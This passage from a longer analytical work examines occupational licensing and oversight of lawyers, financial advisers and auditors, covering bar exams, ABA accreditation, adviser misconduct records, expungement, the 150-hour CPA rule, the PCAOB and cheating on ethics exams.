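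California's February 2025 bar exam showed how easily the pass mark can be moved. To save money, the state bar had replaced the national multiple-choice questions with its own and let candidates take the test remotely. The software crashed or froze for many of them. The bar later disclosed that a contractor had used AI to help draft 23 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions. The state's supreme court lowered the passing score in response, and about 56 percent passed, compared with about 34 percent the previous February. The court also ordered the bar to return to the national questions and in-person testing that July.

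The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which owns the national examination, planned to introduce a new version called NextGen in a first group of states in July 2026 and retire the old one by 2028. NextGen requires less memorisation and tests more practical skills, such as research, negotiation and advising clients. This answers a common complaint about the content, but nobody will know for years whether the new examination predicts good work any better than the old one.

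### Minimum fees and *Goldfarb*

In 1971, a couple named Goldfarb were buying a house in Fairfax County, Virginia. Their lender required title insurance, which required someone to check that the seller owned the property. Only a member of the Virginia State Bar could legally do this. The first lawyer they asked quoted 1 percent of the property's value, the minimum on a schedule published by the county bar association. They wrote to 36 others, and none of the 19 who replied offered a lower price.

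The county association was voluntary and had no power to punish anyone, but the state bar did. The state bar had issued an opinion that a lawyer who habitually charged less than the local minimum would be presumed guilty of misconduct, though it had never disciplined anyone for this. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the threat of discipline, together with lawyers' wish to follow professional norms and their confidence that colleagues wouldn't undercut them, was enough to make the fee schedule illegal price-fixing.

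The bar argued that the fee schedule was only advice, that law was a learned profession rather than a trade, and that the state's regulation of lawyers exempted their association from antitrust law. The Court rejected all three arguments. It found that Virginia had never required minimum fees, and it treated checking a property title for money as commerce. The bar's claim that law was not a trade was also hard to reconcile with its own 1962 report on fees, which opened with a warning that lawyers were "committing economic suicide as a profession".

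The Court pointed out that the price-fixing was especially harmful because the unauthorised practice rule prevented buyers from taking the work to anyone else. The ruling ended the agreement on prices but left that rule in place, so competition was still restricted. Forty years later, the Court applied antitrust law to a state board of practising dentists in North Carolina.

### The fight over law school accreditation

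Accreditation also gave law professors and deans an opportunity to profit, because they ran the ABA's accreditation process and worked for the schools they were judging. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1995) alleged that they had captured the process and used it to raise their own pay and improve their working conditions. About 90 percent of the members of the ABA section in charge were legal educators.

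One rule required a school's salaries to be comparable with those at other accredited schools. Suppose three schools pay 80, 90 and 100. If the first has to match the average, it raises its pay to 90, which lifts the average to 93. The second school is now below average and has to raise its pay too. Schools could also compare themselves with higher-paying schools. Other rules barred accredited schools from accepting credits from unaccredited American schools and excluded for-profit schools, which tended to pay less. Students paid for much of the added cost through their fees.

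The ABA settled without admitting the allegations. The settlement ended the salary rules, opened proposed changes to public comment and limited deans and faculty to half the seats on the governing council. The government left most of the educational standards for the ABA to review, because it accepted that some had a legitimate purpose. The U.S. Department of Justice later announced, in *Justice Department Asks Court to Hold American Bar Association in Civil Contempt* (2006), that the ABA had acknowledged violating the settlement and agreed to pay $185,000.

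States began to withdraw from the arrangement in 2026. In January the Texas Supreme Court took over the approval of law schools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Supreme Court Takes Over Law School Accreditation From ABA* (2026). Florida has allowed for other accreditors since October, although graduates of ABA-accredited schools still qualify, according to FindLaw. Tennessee made a similar change that month, becoming the fifth state to loosen the requirement by the count in The College Fix's *Tennessee becomes 5th state to end ABA's law school accreditation monopoly* (2026).

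These changes have widened access more in the rules than in practice. Marcus (2026) reported in *Florida Supreme Court bumped 'woke' ABA from huge role in Bar admissions* that Texas said it did not expect any immediate change to its list of approved schools, Tennessee kept the ABA council as an approved accreditor, and Florida had no replacement ready. Arizona went further and approved a law school without ABA accreditation. Its supreme court cited a need for more lawyers and cheaper legal education, according to Law360's *Arizona Court Approves State's First Non-ABA Law School*. Graduates of such a school may find it hard to practice in other states, because most still require an ABA-accredited degree.

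In supporting Texas and Florida, the Federal Trade Commission repeated much of the argument from the 1995 case that lawyers and law schools gain from keeping out cheaper competitors. In *Why All the Controversy Over ABA Accreditation of Law Schools?*, Wendel (2026) doubts that competition is the real motive. He points to conservative anger over an ABA standard, since repealed, that required schools to show a commitment to racial and gender diversity. He is probably right about the politics, but that doesn't affect whether the economic argument is correct.

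The ABA council also needs federal recognition. Education Department staff recommended withdrawing it in August 2026, and an advisory committee deadlocked the next month. In November, Hill (2026) reported in *ABA Legal Ed council votes to loosen faculty, course requirements* that the council had relaxed several standards while awaiting a decision. It dropped the rule that full-time faculty must teach nearly all first-year classes, which the Justice Department had considered challenging in 1995. Texas may yet return to ABA accreditation. Maggie Ellis, who was elected chief justice that month, wants the court to reconsider the matter, Hill (2026) reported in *Texas' chief justice-elect wants to bring back ABA accreditation*.

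### The bar's defence

The bar defends the examination as an independent check on law schools, which collect fees from the students they pass. Grading standards differ between schools, and clients can't tell a demanding school from a lax one. The National Conference of Bar Examiners made this argument in 2020, when the pandemic led several states to consider admitting graduates without a test, known as diploma privilege. It warned that this would shift the job of protecting the public from the courts to the schools, with no consistent final check. Nevada's supreme court agreed and kept its examination. Critics reply that law school grades already predict examination results. But the correlation between grades and scores in a New York study was 0.68, which leaves more than half of the variation in scores unexplained, although some of that is chance.

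The bar can also answer the objection about repeat attempts, because a candidate who fails, studies for six months and passes has learned something, which is the purpose of the requirement. Low rates of discipline do not prove that clients would be safe without an examination, since few clients can recognise bad legal work.

Defenders of the ban on unlicensed practice argue mainly that some legal mistakes can't be undone. A missed deadline can end a valid claim, and a badly drafted will may be discovered only after its author has died. Lawyers must keep clients' secrets, avoid conflicts of interest and hold clients' money separately, and they can lose their livelihood if they don't. An unlicensed adviser may owe none of these duties. Incompetent advocates also waste the time of courts and opponents, who had no part in hiring them. Most states also bar outsiders from owning law firms, because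 an investor might press lawyers to settle cases quickly or sell clients services they don't need. Even in *Goldfarb*, the Supreme Court accepted that states have a compelling interest in regulating lawyers, who are officers of the courts.

Much of the bar's argument is persuasive for a criminal trial or a large estate, but less so when the alternative to an unlicensed adviser is no adviser. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little help with 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. The duties the bar describes could also apply to people with less training than a lawyer, and three states have tried to arrange this.

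### Washington, Arizona and Utah

In 2012, Washington's supreme court created limited licence legal technicians, who could advise clients on family law without a law degree. They had to take college courses, pass examinations and complete 3,000 hours of work under a lawyer's supervision. At first they could not speak for a client in court. The demanding requirements kept numbers low, which made the programme expensive to run per technician. In 2020, with fewer than 50 technicians in practice, the court voted to stop admitting new ones, citing cost and lack of interest. With so few practitioners, even a low rate of complaints could not have shown whether the idea was safe.

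Arizona dropped its ban on outside ownership of law firms in 2021. Firms with non-lawyer owners, called alternative business structures, need a licence from the supreme court and must employ a lawyer responsible for compliance. The state had licensed more than 100 by 2025, including one owned by the accounting firm KPMG. Lawyers still do the legal work in these firms, so the firms' record can test the bar's fears about investors but not its fears about unqualified advisers. Comparing complaint rates with other states could mislead, because Arizona already had the highest rate in Markovic's table before the reform, at 17.8 a year for every 100 lawyers against an average of 7.3.

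Utah tested both fears in a regulatory sandbox, which opened in 2020 and let approved businesses try outside ownership, non-lawyer advisers and legal software. The regulator supervised riskier services more closely and required businesses to report regularly on what they sold and on complaints. It looked for three kinds of harm: a bad legal result, a failure to use a legal right, and the purchase of an unnecessary service. It reported roughly one complaint of harm for every several thousand services.

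The sandbox's complaint rate can't be compared directly with that of ordinary lawyers, though it looks much lower, because the two rates count different things. If a lawyer handles 100 matters a year, the national average of 7.3 complaints per 100 lawyers is about one for every 1,400 matters. A sandbox "service" could be as small as one form completed by software, and the complaint counts came partly from the businesses themselves. Clients of non-lawyers are also no better at spotting bad advice than clients of lawyers. The figures do make widespread, obvious harm unlikely, and most states have less evidence than this about the effects of their bans. Utah has since moved the office that runs the sandbox into the state bar and now admits only businesses that can show they serve people lawyers don't. The number of participants has fallen sharply.

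## Financial advice: examinations, public records and repeat misconduct

Public records cover American financial advisers more fully than doctors or lawyers. A public database shows which examinations each adviser has passed, where they have worked, and any complaints, firings or convictions that had to be reported. Researchers can therefore follow almost the whole occupation from the entry examination to any later misconduct, and see who hires the offenders.

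### How advisers and brokers qualify

The title "financial adviser" has no legal definition in the United States, as Harvard economist Mark Egan explained in the American Economic Association's *Service quality in the financial advisory industry* (2024). Most people who use it are brokers, who buy and sell investments for clients and give advice as a sideline. Others are investment adviser representatives, who sell advice and owe clients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interests first. About half of brokers are also registered as investment adviser representatives.

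Brokers register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices the industry under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. This registration is really a licence, because nobody may trade securities for the public without it. A candidate takes a general entry examination, which any adult may sit, and then a specialised one, which requires a firm's sponsorship. The specialised examination is usually the Series 7, which covers most kinds of securities. Most states also require the Series 63, on state securities law. Investment adviser representatives usually take the Series 65, or the Series 66 together with the Series 7. Neither brokers nor advisers need a degree.

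The Certified Financial Planner mark is a voluntary credential. The CFP Board, a private non-profit, awards it to people who have a bachelor's degree, complete approved coursework, pass a six-hour examination and have several thousand hours of experience. These requirements are much stricter than the law's, and most states exempt holders from the Series 65. But planners who lose the mark can keep advising. The board has also done a poor job of informing the public about its planners' conduct. In 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* found that the board's website for choosing a planner did not show the complaints and other problems that more than 6,000 of its planners had disclosed to FINRA.

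### How common misconduct is

Those disclosures appear on BrokerCheck, FINRA's free public website. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used the site to build a record of everyone registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015, about 1.2 million people. FINRA sorts disclosures into 23 categories, some of which, such as personal bankruptcy, needn't involve wrongdoing. The study counted six as misconduct: settled customer disputes, customer disputes that ended in an award, firings after allegations, and final regulatory, criminal and civil findings.

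On this definition, 7.28 percent of advisers had a misconduct record, and about 0.6 percent gained a new entry each year. A settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a firm may sometimes settle a weak claim just to end it. But the median payment was $40,000, which is a lot to pay over a weak claim, and Egan and colleagues got similar results when they counted only clearer cases of dishonesty, such as fraud and unauthorised trading.

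The more troubling finding is how often the same people reoffend. The working-paper version reports that 27 percent of currently registered advisers with a record had two or more entries, while the published summary puts repeat offenders at roughly a third. To see how many repeats bad luck alone would produce, suppose every adviser faces the same 0.6 percent risk each year. Advisers stayed in the data for an average of 3.6 years after their first offence, so the chance of a second would be

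1 − (1 − 0.006)<sup>3.6</sup> ≈ 2.1 percent.

The actual share is more than ten times that. Some advisers have riskier jobs than others, since those who never meet clients have little chance to cheat them. To allow for this, Egan and colleagues compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Those with a record were still 2.4 percentage points more likely to offend in a given year, which makes them about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. The risk fades slowly, from 11 percent in the year after an offence to 1.5 percent in the ninth.

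### Fired by one firm, hired by another

Employers react fairly strongly to misconduct. The table shows where advisers were a year later. The figures for other advisers are calculated from the study's turnover rates.

| One year later | Advisers with new misconduct | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Same firm | 52% | 81% |
| Another firm in the industry | 21% | 10% |
| Out of the industry | 27% | 9% |

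Nearly half of offenders leave their firm, but 44 percent of those who leave find another job in the industry within a year, close to the 52 percent rate for other advisers who leave. So almost three quarters of offenders are still advising a year later. The 27 percent who are "out of the industry" may still work in finance, because someone with a state insurance licence can sell fixed annuities without registering with FINRA.

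FINRA removes fewer people than employers do. It suspended or barred roughly 700 advisers in 2015. About 0.6 percent of the roughly 644,000 registered advisers acquire a misconduct entry each year, which suggests about 3,900 did so in 2015. The advisers FINRA disciplined aren't exactly the same group as those with new entries, and some entries don't deserve a suspension, but most offenders evidently keep the licence.

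Compared with colleagues who left the same employer at the same time, offenders who found new jobs tended to join firms that were about 25 percent smaller, paid almost $15,000 a year less and already employed more people with misconduct records. Those firms were also less likely to fire advisers for new offences. Egan and colleagues call this pattern "matching on misconduct". Nearly one in five advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

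Such firms keep their customers even though anyone can look up an adviser for free. Egan and colleagues suggest that some clients don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. Misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary households than at those serving only wealthy or institutional clients, and in counties with more retirees and fewer college graduates. These are correlations, and misconduct was also more common in richer counties, where there is more money to take. Still, they fit the idea that a public record mostly protects people who already know to check it.

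Publicity aimed at firms may work better. The 2016 draft of the study listed the 20 large firms with the highest misconduct rates. In *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (2024), the same economists, Egan, Matvos and Seru, found that the share of advisers with misconduct records at those firms had fallen from about 12.3 to 11 percent, while the share at the next 20 firms, which the draft hadn't named, barely changed. This is decent evidence that the firms cared about being listed, but weaker evidence that clients were safer, because a firm can lower its share by letting offenders go, and many of them would then find work at unlisted firms.

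### Deleting the record

BrokerCheck is useful only if its entries stay there. Brokers can ask an arbitrator to expunge, or delete, a customer complaint on the ground that the claim was false or clearly mistaken, or that the broker wasn't involved. *Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) covers 6,660 expungement requests filed between 2007 and 2016, equivalent to about 12 percent of the allegations that customers and firms made. Arbitrators granted 84 percent of the requests they decided on the merits.

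A high success rate could reflect which brokers apply, so it doesn't prove that the process for deleting complaints is too lenient. Brokers say applying usually costs $25,000 to $50,000, so presumably those with hopeless cases don't apply. Some brokers never consider applying. When Honigsberg and Jacob called 554 brokers about deletion, only 19 agreed to talk, and several of those were surprised to learn that complaints against them were public.

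Brokers who won deletion of complaints were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. Part of the gap arises because brokers who sought deletion were much more likely to deal with the public and had longer careers. But brokers cleared of false complaints should behave about as well as others in similar jobs, so it is hard to believe that the gap would be this large if arbitrators were mostly deleting false complaints. One broker had a complaint deleted in 2011 and showed a clean record until December 2012, then received three more disclosures and was eventually barred.

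Honigsberg and Jacob also examined whether deletion itself leads to more misconduct. FINRA draws up a random list of possible arbitrators for each case, and some arbitrators grant far more requests than others. A broker who draws a lenient list is therefore more likely to win, for reasons unrelated to the complaint. Using this random variation, they estimated that brokers who won because of a lenient draw went on to have 0.31 more years with an allegation than those who lost because of a strict one, and were 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm.

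The first of those estimates needs some care because it counts later allegations that were themselves deleted, and repeat deletions seem to account for much of the effect. Some brokers may have learned that requests for deletion succeed. Deletion could also plausibly lead to worse behaviour, because FINRA punishes repeat offenders more heavily and a deleted offence no longer counts as a first one.

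Brokers also complain, fairly, that FINRA posts many allegations without checking them. A customer can name the wrong person. Employers also report why an adviser left, and the adviser may dispute the reason. *Advisor wins U5 expungement after accusing Ameriprise of defamation* (Shaw, 2026) describes an adviser who won deletion of her former firm's entry. She said the firm had turned against her after she raised concerns about unethical practices. A regulator that wants a complete record will publish some false accusations, so it needs a way to remove them if the record is to be fair. Honigsberg and Jacob would rather have regulators check more entries before publishing them than leave arbitrators to delete them later.

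FINRA tightened its rules on expunging customer disputes from brokers' records in October 2023. When a broker files a request separately from the customer's own case, three randomly chosen, specially trained arbitrators must now all agree to grant it, and state regulators can take part. Britton (2023), in *PIABA*, reported a study by investors' lawyers which found that arbitrators granted about 90 percent of these separate requests before the change. The figures since then come from FINRA's *Expungement of Customer Dispute Information*, and one case can involve several complaints.

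| Period | Cases filed | Complaints decided | Deletions granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 144 | 62 | 38 | 61% |
| 2025 | 313 | 254 | 174 | 69% |
| January–February 2026 | 29 | 61 | 46 | 75% |

The new rules made deletion harder at first, but filings more than doubled in 2025 and the success rate has gradually risen again. Brokers may be choosing better cases, or their lawyers may have learned which arguments persuade the new panels. Rozen reported in *Expungement Requests at Finra Drop Nearly 80% Following Reforms* that some brokers were instead filing directly in court or using private arbitration services that keep their decisions secret. A court must still approve any deletion, and FINRA can object there.

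### Does it matter what the examination tests?

We can learn little about an examination by comparing advisers who passed it with those who didn't. In the data that Egan and colleagues used, advisers who had passed the Series 65 or 66 were about 50 percent more likely than the average adviser to acquire a misconduct entry. Passing either examination qualifies people to run clients' investments, which gives them more opportunity to do harm.

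*Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) makes a much better comparison, between advisers who took the Series 66 examination before and after its content changed. The examination has one section on rules and ethics, such as which business practices the law prohibits, and another on technical matters, such as how investments work. Rules and ethics made up 80 percent of the examination until the end of 2009 and 50 percent afterwards, with technical questions making up the rest. Both groups of advisers hold the same qualification and may do the same work, but the earlier group had to study rules and ethics much more thoroughly to get it.

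The researchers compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the version of the examination with more on rules and ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. If the starting rate is the industry average of 0.6 percent a year, that means about 15 fewer advisers with new misconduct per 10,000 each year. The benefit to any one client is small, but the extra material adds almost no burden because candidates had to take an examination anyway.

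This is among the best evidence from any profession that the content of an entry test can affect later conduct. The test changed for everyone on a fixed date, so the difference doesn't come from conscientious candidates choosing the harder ethics paper. Comparing colleagues in the same office also removes much of the influence of bad firms, which is large in this industry. The outcome is recorded misconduct over several years, not answers to a questionnaire at the end of a course. The studies of the bar examination had no comparison this close.

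Advisers who qualified before 2010 may differ from those who qualified later in ways other than the test. They had more experience, but Egan and colleagues found slightly more misconduct among experienced advisers, so this should have made the older group look worse. A more serious objection is that the financial crisis may have changed who wanted to become an adviser at about the time the examination changed. But Kowaleski and colleagues concluded that selection into the qualification did not seem to explain the whole result. They also found that advisers who had passed the ethics-heavy version were more likely to leave employers caught up in scandals, and that their departures predicted future scandals. This looks more like a difference in what advisers thought acceptable than in how many rules they knew.

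The result doesn't show that requiring an examination is better than requiring none, because everyone in the study had passed one. It also doesn't show that advisers gave better advice. An honest adviser can still recommend an expensive fund, and the technical questions that replaced the ethics questions may have helped clients in ways that don't appear in disciplinary records.

### Australia raises the bar

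Australia tried a much larger change. Until the end of 2018, a person could become a financial adviser there without a degree or a national examination. A law passed in February 2017 required anyone who became an adviser from January 2019 to hold an approved degree, complete a supervised year of work and pass a national examination on law, ethics and how to construct advice. Existing advisers also had to pass the examination and bring their education up to the new standard. A compulsory code of ethics followed in January 2020. One of its twelve standards forbids advisers to act where they have a conflict of interest.

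Regulators had good reason to act. In January 2018, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission reported on advice given by the country's largest banks and a big wealth manager. Much of the advice was to move retirement savings into the institution's own products. In three quarters of the files it reviewed, advisers had not shown that they complied with their legal duty to act in the client's best interests.

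Australia had about 28,000 advisers at the end of 2018 and fewer than 16,000 five years later. The research firm Adviser Ratings put the median annual fee at about A$2,500 in 2018, A$3,500 in 2021 and nearly A$4,000 in 2023. That is a rise of almost 60 percent, while consumer prices rose by about a fifth. Part of the increase came from a change in clients, because advisers with too much work tended to drop people with small balances.

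The new qualifications did not cause the whole decline. The starting figure is inflated because people hurried onto the register before 2019 to count as existing advisers. A royal commission exposed serious misconduct in 2018, and the big banks then largely abandoned financial advice. The government also ended the remaining commissions on old investment products in January 2021. About nine in ten of those who sat the examination eventually passed, so most of the roughly 12,000 advisers who left cannot have failed it. Many were near retirement and probably decided that studying for a degree wasn't worth it. A requirement can shrink a profession by discouraging people from trying to meet it, as Israel's relicensing examination did with some Soviet doctors.

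The evidence on quality is thinner. Bad advice continued after the reform. More than 11,000 Australians put about A$1 billion of retirement savings into two investment schemes, Shield and First Guardian, which collapsed in 2024 and 2025. Many of them invested on the recommendation of licensed advisers, after the examination and the code had taken effect.

The government has been relaxing the requirements for advisers in stages. It gave existing advisers an extra year to pass the examination and two extra years, until January 2026, to meet the education standard. In 2023 it exempted advisers with at least ten years' experience and a clean disciplinary record from the education standard, in effect grandfathering them after the fact. By March 2025 the shortage of affordable advice had become a political problem, and the government proposed letting new advisers qualify with a degree in any subject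 and some study of finance, economics or accounting, instead of an approved degree in financial advice. It also planned a new class of adviser with a diploma, who would work for institutions such as pension funds and insurers and handle simpler questions.

### Britain changes pay as well

On 31 December 2012, Britain raised its standards more modestly and also changed how advisers earn their money. Retail investment advisers now needed a qualification roughly equal to the first year of a degree, one level higher than before. They could no longer take commission from the companies whose investments they recommended, and had to charge clients an agreed fee instead. Adviser numbers fell from about 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 a year later.

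The two rules took effect together, so we can't tell from the fall in numbers which one caused it. Some advisers retired rather than take more examinations. Banks could easily have paid for their staff to study, but they cut back sharply on advice because customers with modest savings would not pay openly for something that had seemed free.

The effect of the payment rule is clearer in what advisers sold. A review that the regulator commissioned in 2014 found that sales had fallen for the kinds of product that had paid higher commissions. Better education might have made advisers a little more sceptical of those products, but removing the reward for selling them is a much more direct explanation. The review also found signs that advice had become more expensive for some clients.

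Australia's timetable helps a little in separating the effects of the two rules. Australia banned commissions on new investment products in 2013, more than five years before the degree requirement, and adviser numbers did not collapse until after 2018. That suggests a ban on commissions need not cause such a collapse by itself, although the change was easier for Australian advisers than for British ones because they could keep collecting commissions on most of their old business until 2021.

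## Company auditors and other inspectors paid by those they inspect

Britain changed what financial advisers sold by changing who paid them. Payment is an even bigger problem for company auditors, because the audited company pays for the opinion that investors and lenders rely on.

### How an accountant comes to sign a company's accounts

American public companies must publish yearly accounts with an independent auditor's opinion on whether those accounts are fair. Only licensed certified public accountants (CPAs) may give that opinion. State boards of accountancy grant the licence to people who have completed enough college study, passed a four-part national examination and worked for a time under supervision. Many states also require an ethics examination. A new CPA usually spends years on audits led by others before becoming a partner. The firm signs the opinion in its name, and one partner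 is responsible for the work.

Auditors first work out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong, for instance because staff who earn bonuses for sales may record those sales too early. They check samples of transactions against contracts and bank records, ask banks to confirm what they hold and customers to confirm what they owe, and question management's estimates. The auditors judge how much evidence is enough, and investors see their opinion but not the evidence behind it.

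### The 150-hour rule

States traditionally required 120 semester hours of college, about four years, for an accounting license. In the 1980s several companies failed soon after receiving clean audit opinions, and Congress held hearings on the auditors' part in the savings and loan crisis. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) responded with reforms that it called self-regulation, including a requirement that new members have 150 hours of study. In 1988, 84 percent of the members who voted backed this requirement, which did not apply to them. Florida had already made the 150-hour rule law in 1983, and all 54 American licensing jurisdictions eventually followed.

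Most states kept their existing list of required courses when they added the extra hours, so a candidate could fill the fifth year with a second major or classes unrelated to accounting. Oklahoma's first bill would have required graduate courses, but it failed after four-year universities lobbied against it, and lawmakers then passed a looser version.

States adopted the rule at different times, so *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2022) could compare states that had it with states that didn't yet. The fuller working-paper version (Barrios, 2021) reports that the number of first-time examination candidates fell by about 15 percent. Part of the early fall may have been due to candidates taking the examination sooner to avoid the rule, since their number rose by 21 percent in the year before it took effect. But numbers stayed lower for up to three years.

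The rule removed strong candidates as well as weak ones. The number who failed all four parts at one sitting fell by 14 percent, and the number who passed all four fell by 10 percent. The difference between the two falls is small enough to be chance. Most of the weakest candidates would have failed anyway, so keeping them out did little for clients. The lost wages may have put off strong candidates, as with some Soviet doctors in Israel.

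To test whether the rule affected quality, Barrios collected the online résumés of about 17,600 CPAs in eleven states. Those who had qualified under the rule were not promoted or made partner any faster than similar CPAs who hadn't. They stayed in public accounting about as long, and the job descriptions on their résumés were no better written. Promotion is a rough measure of audit quality, since accountants can be promoted for winning clients as well as for catching errors. The data could show some differences, though, since CPAs with master's degrees were promoted faster. An earlier draft of *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* had reported higher wages and quicker exits from public accounting among those under the rule, so the career results seem to depend on the data and method. The fall in candidates is a firmer result, and several earlier studies also found it.

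Sutherland and colleagues (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets*, found that when a fifth year of university was required, entry declined 13 percent more among minority candidates than among others. Their evidence on parents' income and financial aid suggests that much of the difference came from the cost of the extra year.

States have begun to reduce the amount of study they require of accountants. Ohio changed its law in January 2025, and Virginia, Utah, Tennessee, Georgia and Texas were among those that followed. Their laws generally let a candidate with an ordinary bachelor's degree qualify by passing the examination and working for two years instead of one. At least half the states have now created routes that require less study, according to Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants?*. The AICPA, worried about a shortage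 of accountants, came to support the change.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Enron had kept large debts out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. In November 2001 it corrected its accounts for the years since 1997 and cut its reported profits by almost $600 million. It filed for bankruptcy the next month.

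Andersen's audit partners held valid licences, and the firm does not seem to have lacked knowledge. Carl Bass, a partner in the group that advised Andersen's auditors on difficult accounting, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron work. In 2000 Andersen had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and another $27 million from consulting and other work for the company. At a meeting in February 2001 on whether to keep Enron as a client, partners noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year.

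A licensing board could do little about this in advance. State boards checked accountants when they entered the profession and mostly waited for complaints after that. The large firms reviewed one another's work, and Deloitte had just given Andersen a favourable review, which Andersen published in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy.

Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents as investigators closed in, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It gave up auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but that was too late to save the firm. Its collapse left large companies with four big auditors to choose from, which makes it harder for any regulator to threaten one of them with closure.

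### The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still paid their auditors under the act, but a committee of independent directors had to do the hiring. The act also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit and required the lead partner to hand over to someone else after five years.

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that oversees the auditors. Brundage and colleagues use it as their model for AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members and approves its budget and the fee that funds it. Only two of the five members may be current or former CPAs, so accountants can't dominate the board the way doctors dominate Georgia's medical board.

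A firm must register with the PCAOB before it may audit a public company, so registration is in effect a second licence, held by the firm. Registration is weak evidence of a firm's experience, because 863 of the 1,444 registered firms do none of the audits that the board oversees, according to CAalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026).

The board's more important power is inspection. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones once every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). Inspectors select some audits, often the riskier ones, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. The most serious finding, in Part I.A of the inspection report, is that the auditors did not have enough evidence for their opinion, though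 the accounts may still have been right. The board can fine firms and individuals, and suspend or bar them from auditing public companies.

*Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports the largest firms' results in the 2025 inspections.

| Firm | Inspected audits without enough evidence, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Deloitte | 5% |
| EY | 5% |
| PwC | 9% |
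| KPMG | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 33% |
| BDO | 34% |

The combined rate for the first four, known as the Big Four, was 26 percent in 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Auditors of brokerage firms did worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66 percent of the audits they examined in 2025, down from more than 75 percent the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

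CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) points out that improvement sped up as the rate approached zero, when one would expect it to slow. The fall is too large to be chance. The audits may have improved, the inspectors may have become more lenient or chosen easier cases, or the firms may have learned what inspectors look for. The published rates aren't enough to tell which. The board's change of chairman in 2026 can't explain much of the fall, because the inspections took place in 2025, when the acting chair was already predicting lower rates.

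Firms have a motive to prepare for inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then reviewed the files before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. When a firm can anticipate an inspection, the results reflect how well it prepares as much as how well it normally works.

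The board is weaker than it was. It survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it in 2025, and that December it cut its 2026 budget by 9 percent, to $362.1 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025). Its 2027 budget, which the SEC still has to approve, is $350 million (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). The SEC also replaced most of the board's members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor who held several leadership roles at the firm (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*).

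In August 2026 the board planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The board continues to enforce its rules, and in November it set up five specialist enforcement units (Bramwell 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). Its new plan aims investigations at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That could focus scarce staff on the worst cases, but a poor audit does no visible damage if the company happens not to fail, and inspections exist partly to catch such audits.

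The board still depends on the SEC, despite the limit on how many of its members can be accountants. The SEC controls the board's money and membership, and has changed the membership after past changes of administration. An inspector in this position can become stricter or more lenient after an election without any change in the law.

### Cheating on ethics examinations

In June 2022 EY agreed to pay the SEC $100 million, then the agency's largest penalty against an audit firm. EY admitted that over several years 49 of its American audit staff had sent or received answer keys for the ethics examinations that CPAs must pass. Hundreds more had cheated on courses they needed to keep their licences, and others knew about it and said nothing.

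EY's dealings with the SEC made its penalty larger. In 2019, the SEC asked EY about cheating, just after fining KPMG over similar behaviour and the stolen inspection lists. EY's reply gave the impression that it had no current problem, although an employee had recently reported one. EY then investigated and confirmed that people had cheated, but did not correct its reply.

KPMG's Dutch firm did much the same. In April 2024 the PCAOB fined it $25 million, the board's largest penalty until then. Between 2017 and 2022, more than 500 people there had shared answers to compulsory training tests, on subjects including professional ethics and independence. Partners took part, as did the head of the audit practice, whom the board fined $150,000 and barred for life. The firm had falsely told investigators that it knew nothing about the cheating until a whistleblower came forward. A year later the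 board also fined the Dutch firms of Deloitte, PwC and EY for answer sharing.

Most auditors at these firms may never have cheated, but the cases show that passing an ethics test is poor evidence of honesty, because a dishonest candidate can copy the answers and get the same certificate as everyone else. At KPMG in the United States, some staff changed a number in a web link to lower the pass mark, and passed with fewer than a quarter of the answers right.

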